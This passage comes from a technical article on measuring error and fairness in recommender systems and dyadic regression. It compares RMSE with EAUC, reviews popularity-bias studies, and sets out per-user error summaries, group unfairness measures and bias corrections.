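The test set of seventy users is another counterexample to the claim that lower global error guarantees less bias, because the new model lowered global RMSE while making predictions worse for fifty of them. The two could still be correlated despite such exceptions, just as taller people tend to weigh more even though some tall people weigh less than some short ones. To find out whether global error and bias correlate, we have to compare many models on the same data. If the correlation is strong, choosing the model with the lowest RMSE would usually reduce the bias too.

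### Why the two should often move together

EAUC is a weighted sum of the same absolute errors that MAE averages, so a model that is more accurate on every pair does better on both. In the Gaussian example, a model that predicts conditional means misses an outcome at distance $d$ from the average by $(1-w)\,d$ on average, where $w$ is the signal's share of the variance. With a total variance of 1, its MSE is $1-w$, so among models of this kind, the one with the lowest RMSE always has the weakest pull toward the average.

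That changes if a model exaggerates or understates what it has learned. Suppose it multiplies each predicted distance from the average by $c$:

$$\text{MSE} = (1-w) + w(1-c)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{average miss at distance } d = (1-cw)\,d$$

| Model | $w$ | $c$ | RMSE | Share of the distance missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 1 | 0.84 | 70% |
| Better inputs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Original, shrunk | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 85% |
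| Original, stretched | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 55% |
| Original, stretched further | 0.3 | 2 | 1.00 | 40% |

Better inputs improve both RMSE and eccentricity bias, while stretching the predictions improves one and worsens the other. The shrunk model and the first stretched one have the same RMSE, but the shrunk one does much worse on unusual pairs. Whether RMSE and eccentricity bias correlate therefore depends on which models are being compared. The correlation should be positive if the models differ mainly in how much they have learned, and negative if they differ mainly in how far they stretch their predictions.

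Real models with similar RMSEs can differ a lot in how widely their predictions vary. Rastegarpanah and colleagues trained matrix factorisation on MovieLens ratings with two combinations of vector length and penalty. The RMSEs were 0.87 and 0.90, but the variance of a film's predicted ratings across users, averaged over films, was 0.2 for the first and 0.55 for the second (standard deviations of about 0.45 and 0.74 stars). Some of the extra variation was plainly error, so a model with more varied predictions isn't necessarily better at recognising unusual tastes. For the film *Patch Adams*, the second model's predictions covered a much wider range than the actual ratings.

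### Four models on five datasets

Paz-Ruza and colleagues compared four trained models on MovieLens 1M, the drug-response datasets GDSC1 and CTRPv2, and the trade and Kiva data. On CTRPv2, RMSE and EAUC rank models differently. Bayesian SVD++ is a matrix factorisation model that also uses the list of items each user has rated, and GC-MC is a neural network that treats known values as links in a graph.

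| Model on CTRPv2 | RMSE | EAUC | Standard deviation of EAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian SVD++ | 1.244 | 0.074 | 0.011 |
| GC-MC | 1.220 | 0.078 | 0.020 |

On CTRPv2, GC-MC has the lower RMSE and Bayesian SVD++ has the lower EAUC, but their EAUC scores differ by only 0.004. If the standard deviations describe independent runs, the difference in EAUC between one run of each model would have a standard deviation of about 0.023. If the variation is also roughly normal, GC-MC would have the lower EAUC in about 43% of such pairs. Clearly distinguishing a difference this small from chance would take around 130 runs of each model. The CTRPv2 result is therefore weak evidence that the two metrics rank the models differently.

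On MovieLens, RMSE and EAUC rank the four models in nearly the same order. In four of the five datasets, the model with the lowest RMSE also has the lowest or second-lowest EAUC. This is only weak evidence that the metrics are correlated, because if they were unrelated, this would still happen in at least four datasets about 19% of the time.

Four models are too few to show that RMSE and EAUC are uncorrelated. Even if the measured correlation on a dataset were exactly zero, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval would run from −0.96 to +0.96. If anything, the results suggest a positive correlation among models trained in the ordinary way. They still support the claim that RMSE can't replace EAUC.

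### Correcting the Netflix predictions

The clearest case of the metrics moving in opposite directions comes from an experiment in which Paz-Ruza and colleagues changed a model's predictions after training. They started with a model of the Netflix ratings and applied four simple corrections intended to counter eccentricity bias. These are the original model and the two ends of the range:

| Predictions | RMSE | EAUC |
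|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.826 | 0.354 |
| Correction with the smallest increase in RMSE | 0.879 | 0.307 |
| Correction with the largest increase in RMSE | 1.186 | 0.253 |

The mildest correction lowered EAUC by 13% and raised RMSE by 6%. The strongest correction lowered EAUC by a further 0.054 but raised RMSE by a further 0.307. For the same reduction in EAUC, this second step raised RMSE about five times as much as the first.

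The Gaussian formulas may explain why RMSE rises faster as the model is stretched further. The average miss falls linearly as $c$ increases, but the squared error grows with $(1-c)^2$. Stretching the original model in the earlier table by half reduces the miss by 15 percentage points and adds 0.04 to RMSE. Stretching it to double reduces the miss by another 15 points but adds 0.12 to RMSE.

The strongest correction is hard to justify for general use. The corrected model has a higher RMSE than a baseline that always predicts the dyadic mean value, which is just the average of two means and has an RMSE of 0.964 on these data. The corrected model's mean squared error is about 50% higher than that baseline's and about twice the original model's. A team that chose by EAUC alone would still prefer the corrected model to the original.

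The experiment shows that a correction can lower EAUC while raising RMSE. It is weak evidence of how often the two metrics disagree in practice, because the corrections were designed to trade one kind of error for another.

### Lower error for the worst-served group, but not a smaller gap

EAUC pools all the pairs, so it can't show whether errors are spread more evenly over users. Kowald and Lacic (2022) provide better evidence in *Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems*. They took 3,000 users from each of four datasets and split them into thirds by their interest in popular items. They measured this interest as the share of popular items among those a user had rated, except on Last.fm, where they measured how closely a user's listening matched everyone else's.

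They tested four methods. UserKNN predicts a rating from those of similar users, and UserKNNAvg also uses the user's and item's average ratings. NMF is matrix factorisation without negative numbers, and co-clustering sorts users and items into groups. Here are the MAEs on BookCrossing, a book dataset with ratings from 1 to 10. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The average gives each third equal weight, and the gap is the worst-served third's MAE minus the best-served third's.

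| Method | Niche third | Middle third | Popular third | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNNAvg | 1.372 | 1.122 | 1.155 | 1.216 | 0.250 |
| Co-clustering | 1.392 | 1.134 | 1.162 | 1.229 | 0.258 |
| UserKNN | 1.403 | 1.154 | 1.206 | 1.254 | 0.249 |
| NMF | 1.424 | 1.214 | 1.274 | 1.304 | 0.210 |

NMF has the smallest gap, but it is the least accurate method for all three groups. Its gap is smaller because it loses more accuracy for the other two groups than for niche users. UserKNNAvg has a larger gap but is more accurate for niche users.

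The other datasets show a similar split between the error of the worst-served group and the gap:

| Dataset | Lowest average MAE | Lowest MAE for niche users | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | NMF | NMF | UserKNN |
| MovieLens | Co-clustering | Co-clustering | NMF |
| BookCrossing | UserKNNAvg | UserKNNAvg | NMF |
| MyAnimeList | UserKNNAvg | UserKNNAvg and co-clustering | Co-clustering |

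The niche third of users had the highest error with every method on every dataset. The method with the lowest average error was always best or tied for best for this group, but it never had the smallest gap in error between user groups. On three datasets, the four methods ranked the same by average MAE as by niche users' MAE. Niche users make up a third of the average, but excluding them barely changes the ranking.

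The gap, by contrast, has no consistent relationship with average MAE across these four datasets. The rank correlation between them is 0.8 on MovieLens and 0.4 on MyAnimeList, but −0.2 on Last.fm and −0.8 on BookCrossing, for a mean of 0.05. Four methods per dataset are too few to establish that the correlation is zero, but these results don't support using average error to judge how equally a model treats the groups.

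A simple model can also have a small gap in MAE between user groups. Kowald, Mayr and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Accuracy, Miscalibration, and Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, used the same MovieLens and MyAnimeList samples but added a mean-effects predictor, which doesn't learn any user's tastes. On MyAnimeList, its MAEs for the three groups were 0.99, 0.96 and 0.97. The gap of 0.03 is smaller than for any method in the earlier study, and the average error is close to the best. On MovieLens, its average MAE was lower than those of three of the four methods. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model has learned the tastes of niche users.

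Both studies used existing or mostly default settings instead of tuning each method, so another team might rank the methods differently. On BookCrossing and MyAnimeList, the researchers counted a bookmark without a rating as a 5, so some of the error is measured against ratings that nobody gave. Averages over a thousand people can also hide large differences within each group. *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) again reports the worst MAE for niche users on three datasets, but its UserKNN figures for them are identical to those of Kowald and colleagues, so it doesn't appear to be an independent replication.

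Kowald and Lacic found that niche users, who have little interest in popular items, tended to have rated more items than other users. Niche users therefore have more weight in a global average over pairs, unlike the light raters in the earlier example, but the models still predict their ratings less accurately.

Lower error can relate differently to other kinds of unfairness. Two studies compared the popularity of recommended items with the popularity of items the user had already chosen. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (2019), NMF had the lowest MAE and was also the fairest personalised method by this measure. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), NMF, ordinary matrix factorisation and random recommendations were the fairest, but two other methods were the most accurate for every user group. Random recommendations don't favour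 popular books, but they also ignore what a reader likes.

### Can both improve at once?

If no model has any error, no user is worse off than another, so at some point lower error must reduce inequality. In practice, that point is out of reach. Let $m$ be the average of the users' mean squared errors and $M$ the largest value one user's can take. The variance across users then satisfies

$$\text{variance} \le m\,(M-m)$$

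If predictions stay on a scale from 1 to 5, $M$ is 16. Rastegarpanah and colleagues measured a variance of 0.1087 for one model on MovieLens. The formula guarantees a lower variance only if $m$ is below about 0.007, which corresponds to an RMSE of 0.08 stars. That is far below the lowest error a model can reach given how inconsistently people rate.

A model can still become more accurate while its errors become more equal. Rastegarpanah and colleagues added a few invented users to the training data, with ratings chosen to reduce the variance of the real users' errors. With twenty invented users for every thousand real ones, the variance on withheld ratings fell from 0.1087 to 0.0800, and overall accuracy improved. When they compared errors across film genres, five invented users reduced the variance from 0.0088 to 0.0035 and lowered the error for every genre, with documentaries and horror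 films among those that improved the most.

The figure of 0.0800 is the lowest of twenty results on the withheld ratings, so it may slightly understate the inequality. Two of the four ways of choosing the invented ratings gave similar results, between 0.080 and 0.083, whenever there were at least ten invented users. Another reduced the inequality in the training data but, in one test, raised it to 0.1157 on the withheld ratings. The experiment included only the thousand most active users, so it left out people with few ratings.

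Accuracy improved as well, so the original model can't have been the most accurate one available. While a model still has avoidable errors, removing them for the worst-served users lowers both the average error and the inequality between users. Accuracy and fairness are more likely to conflict once a model is close to the best its inputs allow, as when someone stretches predictions that are already conditional means.

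### Signed bias for individual users

None of these comparisons reports whether models with a lower global error have less signed bias for each user or item. EAUC can't show this either, because a correction that lowers EAUC can make one user's signed bias worse.

Take Eli, whose predictions are all half a star too low, and ten other users whose predictions cover only half the distance from the average. All eleven gave four films 2, 3, 3 and 4 stars, and every user and film averages 3. The ten others have predictions of 2.5, 3, 3 and 3.5. Now stretch everybody's predictions away from 3 by a third:

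| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global RMSE | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| EAUC, averaging errors at equal eccentricity | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Signed bias of the ten others | 0 | 0 |
| Eli's signed bias | −0.50 | −0.67 |

Both metrics improve because the correction helps ten of the eleven users. Eli's predictions were already too low on average, and stretching moves that average further from 3. Adding half a star to his original predictions would remove his error, but an evaluator would have to calculate his signed bias separately to know that.

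## Are larger errors on unusual cases unfair or only unpredictable?

An evaluator can sort test pairs by eccentricity because their outcomes are already known, but those outcomes aren't available when the model makes its predictions. Even a model that makes perfect use of its inputs therefore has its largest errors on the most eccentric pairs, and it seems odd to call the best possible predictions unfair.

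### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters do best by predicting disaster every time, because nobody checks the false alarms. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, cite the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

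They demonstrate this with 10,000 simulated outcomes whose variance is 1, one third of it predictable signal and two thirds noise. One forecaster knows the signal and predicts it, which is the best anyone can do. Another always predicts the average. The third, the "extremist", knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every prediction.

| Forecaster | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
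| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is ten times worse overall but more accurate on the highest outcomes, which are about 2.1 above the average. The perfect forecaster predicts a third of that distance, about 0.7, and so misses by 1.4. The extremist's predictions average 3.2 and overshoot by only 1.1.

When the signal is strong enough, the perfect forecaster also scores best on extreme outcomes, so the dilemma arises mainly when outcomes are hard to predict. Film ratings are hard to predict, and even the winning Netflix entry left about three quarters of the variance around the mean-effects estimates unexplained.

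### What it costs to do better on unusual pairs

The same thing happens in the earlier Gaussian example if we double every prediction's distance from the average. The expected miss at an outcome 2 above the average falls from 1.4 to 0.8, but the mean squared error over all pairs rises from 0.7 to 1.0, no better than always predicting the average. The RMSE at different outcomes shows who pays:

| Distance of outcome from average | Best predictor | Doubled predictions |
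|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| All pairs | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Doubling helps only when the outcome is more than about 1.4 from the average, which is true of one pair in six. Nobody can pick out those pairs beforehand, so nobody can apply the doubling to them alone.

EAUC has the same weakness because the weight of each error depends on the outcome. Lerch and colleagues explain that weights of this kind encourage forecasters to depart from their honest estimates. The best strategy is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its weight and forecast from the result. In a large test set, EAUC weights an outcome in inverse proportion to how common its eccentricity is. For a pair with signal $s$, the prediction that minimises expected EAUC is therefore the median of a distribution proportional to

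$$\frac{p(y \mid s)}{p(y)}$$

over the outcomes $y$ that the curve covers. In the Gaussian example, this is a normal distribution centred on $s/0.3$, cut off at the largest eccentricity. If that is 3 and the signal is 0.55, a typical size, the median is about 1.4. A team that tuned its model to minimise EAUC would predict 1.4 above the average for pairs whose outcomes are only 0.55 above it on average.

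*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) makes a similar point about supermarkets. Sales forecasts are expected values, so they are always above zero and are too high for every item that sells nothing on a given day. Even a perfect forecast therefore looks biased when only unsold items are checked. Tichy recommends grouping items by predicted sales instead, as Dobbels and colleagues did with galaxies.

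Fay's model passes that test because it predicts 3 stars for all four of her films, and her ratings average 3. Lerch and colleagues would call such a forecast ideal relative to an empty information set, meaning the best possible forecast for someone who knows nothing about the case. The objection is therefore a defense of a model that uses its information well, but it doesn't settle whether the model's builders should have given it more information.

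### The overdose example

Paz-Ruza and colleagues use a drug overdose to illustrate the danger of eccentricity bias. Suppose patients whose hospital records look the same tolerate 100 mg of a drug on average, with a standard deviation of 20 mg, but one of them tolerates only 60 mg. A doctor who prescribes the average dose gives that patient 40 mg too much.

The objection is right about the prediction. Nothing in the records justifies predicting 60 mg for this patient rather than for any of the others, and moving predictions further from an overall average would shift those for the whole group together.

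But the dose doesn't have to equal the prediction. If each milligram too much does nine times as much harm as each milligram too little, the dose with the lowest expected harm is the one that is too high for only 10% of these patients. With normally distributed tolerances, that is about 74 mg. The sensitive patient now gets 14 mg too much instead of 40 mg. EAUC would not point to this dose, because it treats an overdose and an underdose of the same size alike.

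Suppose a blood test could explain three quarters of the variance in tolerance. The remaining standard deviation would be 10 mg, and the safety margin would shrink from 26 mg to 13 mg. A patient with a predicted tolerance of 60 mg would get 47 mg, and one with a predicted tolerance of 100 mg would get 87 mg. Both would be better off than with 74 mg. If the hospital could easily have run the test, it can't defend the overdose by saying its records didn't predict it.

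### Bad luck that keeps returning

Errors due to chance should be spread fairly evenly across users. In the Gaussian example, 4.6% of outcomes are more than 2 away from the average. If these outcomes were distributed among users at random, only about one in 600 users with twenty ratings would have five or more of them. If an evaluator found that one in twenty such users had that many, something about those users must persist from one rating to the next.

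Larger errors for unusual users could come from stable tastes that the model hasn't learned, in which case better data or a better model would help. These users might also rate erratically, which no model can predict, but they would still get worse recommendations year after year.

A service can at least tell such people how uncertain its predictions are. Lerch and colleagues see no obvious way to give extremes more weight when a forecast is a single number, but there are sound ways to do so when a forecast gives probabilities. One is to score the forecast probability of exceeding each high value, whether or not the outcome is high, so that false alarms count too. In their simulation, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 by this method and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. A film service could report a 30% chance that a viewer will hate a film, and an evaluator could check whether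 viewers given that forecast hate the film 30% of the time.

### Thin data can be a choice

Models also predict poorly for people and items with little data. Sometimes this is unavoidable, as with a new film that nobody has seen, but often it results from how people chose to collect and use the data. For example, laboratories chose which tumours to turn into cell lines, and few of those tumours came from people of African ancestry.

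*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports a less obvious case, from a test of recommenders on 551 ratings by 277 MovieLens members. The researchers trained each model on data up to the start of the month, but 172 of the ratings came from members whose first recorded rating was later than that. The models had no data on these members only because of the update schedule, since the members had typically entered about 100 ratings by the time of the prediction. When the researchers added each member's latest ratings, the correlation between matrix factorisation's predictions and all 551 ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.54.

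### How much of the error is noise?

Researchers can estimate noise by asking people to rate the same thing more than once. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied how inconsistent these repeated ratings are in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, and *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* measured the inconsistency among users of a commercial film site. Jasberg and Sizov found that the magic barrier, the lowest error this noise allows, is itself uncertain. Near the barrier, the same recommender can rank best in one round of ratings and worst in another, even if the same users rate the same items.

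Chen and colleagues report 1,444 cases in which a MovieLens member rated a film twice, with a median gap of three years. The two ratings were identical 49% of the time and had a correlation of 0.86. If the noise in the two ratings is independent, it makes up about 14% of the variance. Jasberg and Sizov's estimate for Netflix corresponds to about 35%.

If Netflix customers were as consistent as these MovieLens members, noise would account for only about 18% of the variance that a mean-effects predictor leaves unexplained, instead of 46%, and most of the shortfall on unusual ratings would be avoidable in principle. The 18% figure could be too low, because people may remember their earlier ratings, and members who answer such prompts may be unusually careful.

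Repeated ratings show how consistent people are, but not how well anyone could have predicted a person's rating before that person watched the film. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by using a prompt on the MovieLens homepage to ask members how they would rate films they hadn't seen, then comparing these guesses with the members' later ratings. The guesses correlated with those ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.59 for a model that combined several recommenders with data on the films and members. Adding the guess to that model lowered its mean squared error from 0.921 to 0.685.

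If the repeated ratings are a fair guide to noise in these 551 ratings, the combined model's original squared error splits roughly as follows:

| Part of the squared error | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed by asking the person | 26% |
| Inconsistent rating | 21% |
| Neither | 53% |

The last part could include patterns that a better model would find, as well as real surprises, such as a film that turns out far better than its trailer. The viewer might give that film five stars every time, but perhaps nobody could have predicted that rating.

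The guesses also show that predictions don't have to stay near the average to be accurate. Films that members expected to give half a star got 0.7 stars on average, and those they expected to give five stars got 4.5. For the 95 guesses that members were most certain about, the guess was off by 0.48 stars on average and matrix factorisation by 0.99. These were mostly films that members expected to love or dislike. Members recorded their certainty before they rated the films, so the comparison avoids the forecaster's dilemma. It is good evidence that a recommender can miss strong reactions that viewers can predict.

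Asking members for guesses wouldn't help everywhere. Members ignored 98.8% of the prompts, and only about 2% of the guesses led to a usable rating. The guesses had their clearest advantage on films with few ratings. On a separate set of older, widely rated films, the recommenders did at least as well as the members.

Noise can also differ between parts of a dataset. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) uses disagreement among raters to estimate the highest correlation any model could reach on a set of items. For speech recordings with bursts of distortion, a sound-quality model had a correlation of 0.39 with people's ratings, and the estimated maximum was 0.70. Noise therefore explains some of the low correlation, but the model captured only about a third of the variance that a perfect model would.

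That method treats disagreement between people as noise, which makes sense when the target is the average quality of a recording. But a recommender should predict how viewers disagree about *Napoleon Dynamite*, so an evaluator would need repeated ratings from the same viewers to estimate the noise.

### Regressing outcomes on predictions

An evaluator without repeated ratings can still check whether a model uses its information well, by fitting a straight line to each user's test pairs:

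$$r_{ui} = a_u + b_u\,\hat r_{ui}$$

If the predictions are conditional means for that user, the slope $b_u$ should be about 1 and the intercept $a_u$ about 0. The predictions vary too little if the slope is above 1 and too much if it is below 1. Here are the four users from the first section and one of the users from the previous section whose predictions covered half the distance. All five gave their films 2, 3, 3 and 4 stars.

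| User | Predictions | Slope | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.1, 2.9, 2.9, 4.1 | 0.98 | Almost nothing |
| Dev | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 0.5 | Differences between films are exaggerated |
| Eli | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1 | The intercept is 0.5, so predictions are too low |
| Half-distance user | 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 | 2 | Differences between films are too small |
| Fay | 3, 3, 3, 3 | None | Predictions don't vary |

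The half-distance user's errors are avoidable, because the model already ranks the films correctly and only has to double the differences. For Fay, the regression can't detect information that the model never had. An evaluator has to add something that was available beforehand, such as the film's director or Fay's own guess, and see whether it predicts the model's errors. In a regression that also included MovieLens's own predictions, Chen and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.62 for the members' guesses and 0.65 for the matrix factorisation predictions, so each contained information that the other lacked.

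Grouping all the predictions by size, even without fitting a line for each member, exposed a fault in MovieLens's own recommender. Films it predicted at 5 stars received an average rating of 3.8, lower than the 4.0 for films it predicted at 4.5.

Fitting a separate line for each user or item takes a lot of data. In the Gaussian example, the slope for a user with 20 test ratings has a standard error of about 0.34, so a slope of 1.5 could well be due to chance. With 200 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.11. The method therefore works better for popular films and widely tested drugs than for users with few ratings.

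### What makes an error unfair?

A large error isn't unfair in itself. Someone who calls it unfair has to show that one person or item does worse than a comparable one, that the difference causes harm, and that somebody could reasonably have prevented it.

EAUC alone can't compare users, because it pools everyone's pairs. Comparing each user's total error is better, but the user with the larger total may have less avoidable error. Suppose one user has a mean squared error of 0.9, of which 0.6 is noise, and another has a mean squared error of 0.6, of which 0.1 is noise. The second user has more avoidable error, 0.5 against 0.3, despite the smaller total.

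These conditions give different verdicts on cases that look similar in an error report:

| Case | Worse than | Harm | Available alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli's predictions are half a star too low | Cora | None if the service only ranks films for him | Add half a star |
| Fay's predictions never vary | Cora | She misses films she would love | Only if some data distinguish those films |
| Models rank cell lines poorly for EGFR inhibitors | Drugs that affect genome integrity | Not measured | Train on similar drugs |
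| Least squares on logarithms predicts too little output for small economies | Large economies | Not measured | Poisson estimation |

The evidence for the two real cases includes a comparison and an alternative but no measured harm. If a bad prediction about a drug is unfair to anyone, it is unfair to the patients the drug would have helped, not to the drug itself.

Doubling every prediction's distance from the average doesn't count as an alternative in this sense, because before the outcomes are known, each user can expect to lose more accuracy on ordinary pairs than they gain on unusual ones. The doubling could be justified if someone showed that errors on unusual pairs do much more harm.

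Whether an error violates individual fairness depends on which users count as similar. If two people have given a service equally many ratings and are equally consistent, a lasting gap in their prediction errors needs an explanation. If one rates erratically, the gap may remain even when the service treats both alike, and closing it could mean making predictions worse for the consistent user.

Group fairness is less sensitive to chance because errors average out over many people. But the groups must be defined before the outcomes are known, which allows a group such as women but rules out "pairs that turned out to be eccentric". Groups can also differ in how consistently their members rate, so a gap in error between them does not prove that the error was avoidable.

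In Yao and Huang's simulated course recommender, an error about unusual people would clearly be unfair. A model that gave every woman the average prediction for women would pass a test for bias in the group's predictions. But it would steer a woman who enjoys engineering away from courses that it recommends to a man with the same interests, even though a single question at enrolment could have revealed her interests.

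## How can errors per user and per item be reported and reduced?

An evaluator can compute an error for every user and item, but tens of thousands of figures are too many to read, so a report has to summarise them. The choice of summary determines which kinds of unfairness a reader can see.

### Averaging over users

The simplest change is to average within each user before averaging over users. Massa and Avesani (2007), in *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, call the result the mean absolute user error (MAUE). If $U$ is the set of test users,

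$$\text{MAUE} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i\in T_u}|e_{ui}|$$

Massa and Avesani tested it on data from Epinions, a consumer review site where 53% of the 49,290 users had written fewer than five reviews. They compared collaborative filtering, which relies on people with similar ratings, with a method that relies on people the user had marked as trustworthy. They also tried the plain average of everyone's ratings.

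| Method | MAE | MAUE | Ratings it could predict | Users with at least one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 0.843 | 0.938 | 51% | 41% |
| Trusted users | 0.832 | 0.790 | 28% | 47% |
| Average of all ratings | 0.821 | 0.843 | 88% | 99% |

Collaborative filtering and the trust method almost tie on MAE, but the trust method does clearly better on MAUE. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the methods could make predictions for different sets of ratings. Collaborative filtering made predictions for only 3% of the users with fewer than five reviews, so its MAUE leaves out nearly all the people the metric was meant to include. A fairer test would make every model predict every test pair, using an average when it has no better prediction.

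The same metric name can also refer to different averages. *A Comprehensive Review on Non-Neural Networks Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Systems* (Wenga, Fansi and colleagues, 2021) defines MAE and RMSE as averages over users. In the seventy-user example, the old model's "RMSE" could therefore be 0.895 (over pairs), 1.30 (the average of the users' own RMSEs) or 1.34 (the root of the user-averaged squared error).

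### What each summary detects

MAUE is still a single average, so it can't show whether errors differ between users. An evaluator can also report the average error for the tenth of users with the largest errors, or the variance of users' mean squared errors. Averaging signed bias over users would let Eli's −0.5 cancel another user's +0.5, so the evaluator can instead report the share of users whose bias exceeds half a star.

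| Summary | Less accurate for some users (Dev) | Constantly too high or too low (Eli) | Pulled toward the averages (Fay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-averaged error | No | No | No |
| Error of the worst tenth | Yes | Only as a large error | Only as a large error |
| Variance of per-user error | Yes | Not if all users have the same bias | Not if all users have the same pull |
| Signed bias per user | No | Yes | No |
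| Error plotted against eccentricity | No | No | Yes |

All of these work for items too, and an evaluator needs both versions. If a model predicts a film's ratings half a star too low for everyone, the error is spread over thousands of users and may not put any of them in the worst tenth.

### Errors computed from five ratings

Per-user figures are unreliable when users have few test ratings. Suppose a model serves everyone equally well, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.9 stars. Every user's true RMSE is then 0.9, but the measured values vary by chance:

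| Test ratings per user | Range of 95% of measured RMSEs | Measured RMSE of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37–1.44 | 1.38 |
| 20 | 0.62–1.18 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.78–1.02 | 1.01 |

With five ratings each, the worst tenth of users looks about 50% worse than the true figure, even though the model serves all users equally well. Chance also inflates the variance across users. It alone gives their mean squared errors a variance of $2\sigma^4/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $n$ is the number of ratings per user. With five ratings, that variance is 0.26 here.

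One remedy is to split each user's test ratings in half at random, use one half to find the tenth of users with the highest error, and measure those users' error on the other half. In this example, the second half would correctly give an error of about 0.9. If their error were still high in the second half, their disadvantage would be real.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a single user's average error is known. An average error of −0.6 stars over five ratings has a 95% interval from about −1.4 to +0.2, so the model's predictions for that user may not be biased. The same average over 100 ratings has an interval from −0.78 to −0.42, which excludes zero.

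Pooling gives a better single estimate by combining the user's own figure with what is typical of all users. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true biases across users, and $s$ the standard deviation of one user's errors around their bias. If the biases average zero, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat b_u = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar e_u \qquad \text{where} \qquad k = \frac{s^2}{\tau^2}$$

This has the same form as the penalised offset in matrix factorisation. If $s$ is 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.3, then $k$ is 9. The average error of −0.6 gives a bias estimate of −0.21 after five ratings and −0.55 after a hundred.

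### Four measures for two groups

Pooling whole groups of users reduces noise further. As well as value and absolute unfairness, Yao and Huang define measures of underestimation and overestimation. If $\bar e_{gi}$ and $\bar e_{hi}$ are the average signed errors of a disadvantaged group $g$ and an advantaged group $h$ on item $i$, and $m$ is the number of items, then

$$\text{value} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \left|\bar e_{gi} - \bar e_{hi}\right| \qquad\quad \text{absolute} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Big|\,|\bar e_{gi}| - |\bar e_{hi}|\,\Big|$$

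$$\text{underestimation} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Big|\max(0,-\bar e_{gi}) - \max(0,-\bar e_{hi})\Big|$$

$$\text{overestimation} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Big|\max(0,\bar e_{gi}) - \max(0,\bar e_{hi})\Big|$$

Underestimation matters most when a missed recommendation does the harm, as when a student never hears of a course she would excel in. Overestimation matters when bad recommendations waste people's time. Three invented courses show how the measures differ:

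| Course | Average error, women | Average error, men | Value | Absolute | Under | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Statistics | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Latin | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions for Latin are too low for everyone. This is unfair to the course but not to either group, so only a signed bias for each item would reveal it.

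By these formulas, value unfairness always equals the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness. Some published results fit this, but on MovieLens the two parts add up to 0.260, while the reported value unfairness is 0.234. The code probably computed something slightly different from the formulas.

### Disparities inside a group

All four measures depend on how the evaluator defines the groups. This is harder with dyadic data because both members of a pair can belong to a group. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) shows the problem in link prediction, which estimates which pairs in a network are or will become connected. Fairness research in that field often checks whether pairs within a group and pairs across groups get similar scores. This puts pairs of two men and pairs of two women in the same category, so a model could fill its list of suggested friendships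 with pairs of men, leave out pairs of women, and still pass the check.

The same thing can happen with signed errors. If predictions are 0.3 too high for pairs of men and 0.3 too low for an equal number of pairs of women, the average error for same-gender pairs is zero. If the average for mixed pairs is also zero, the merged comparison shows perfect fairness.

Mattos and colleagues instead treat each type of pair separately. At each position in the ranked list, their metric compares the mix of pair types so far with the mix in the original network, giving more weight to positions near the top. Their method, MORAL, trains a separate model for each type of pair and fills each position with a pair of the type that keeps the mix closest to the target.

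*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and confirmed that the merged comparison barely responds when exposure shifts between the two kinds of same-group pairs. It also found faults in the original code, which computed the target mix from individuals instead of pairs. After corrections, MORAL still had the best or joint best fairness score on all six networks, but its lead was small. The measured accuracy of an older re-ranking method on its top 1,000 Facebook links rose from 0% to 97%, the same as MORAL's.

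A perfect score on this metric means only that the ranking preserves the existing mix. If women are already poorly connected in the network, a model that keeps them poorly connected scores well. The metric also measures positions in a ranking rather than errors in predicted values, so it supports the warning about merged groups but does not show how common the problem is in dyadic regression.

### Removing an offset after training

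The easiest way to reduce signed bias is to measure it and subtract it. Igel and Oehmcke (2022), in *Remember to Correct the Bias When Using Deep Learning for Regression!*, explain why neural networks often need this correction. When a model with a free constant term exactly minimizes the squared error, its training errors add up to zero. But people usually stop training a network before it reaches that minimum, so some bias can remain.

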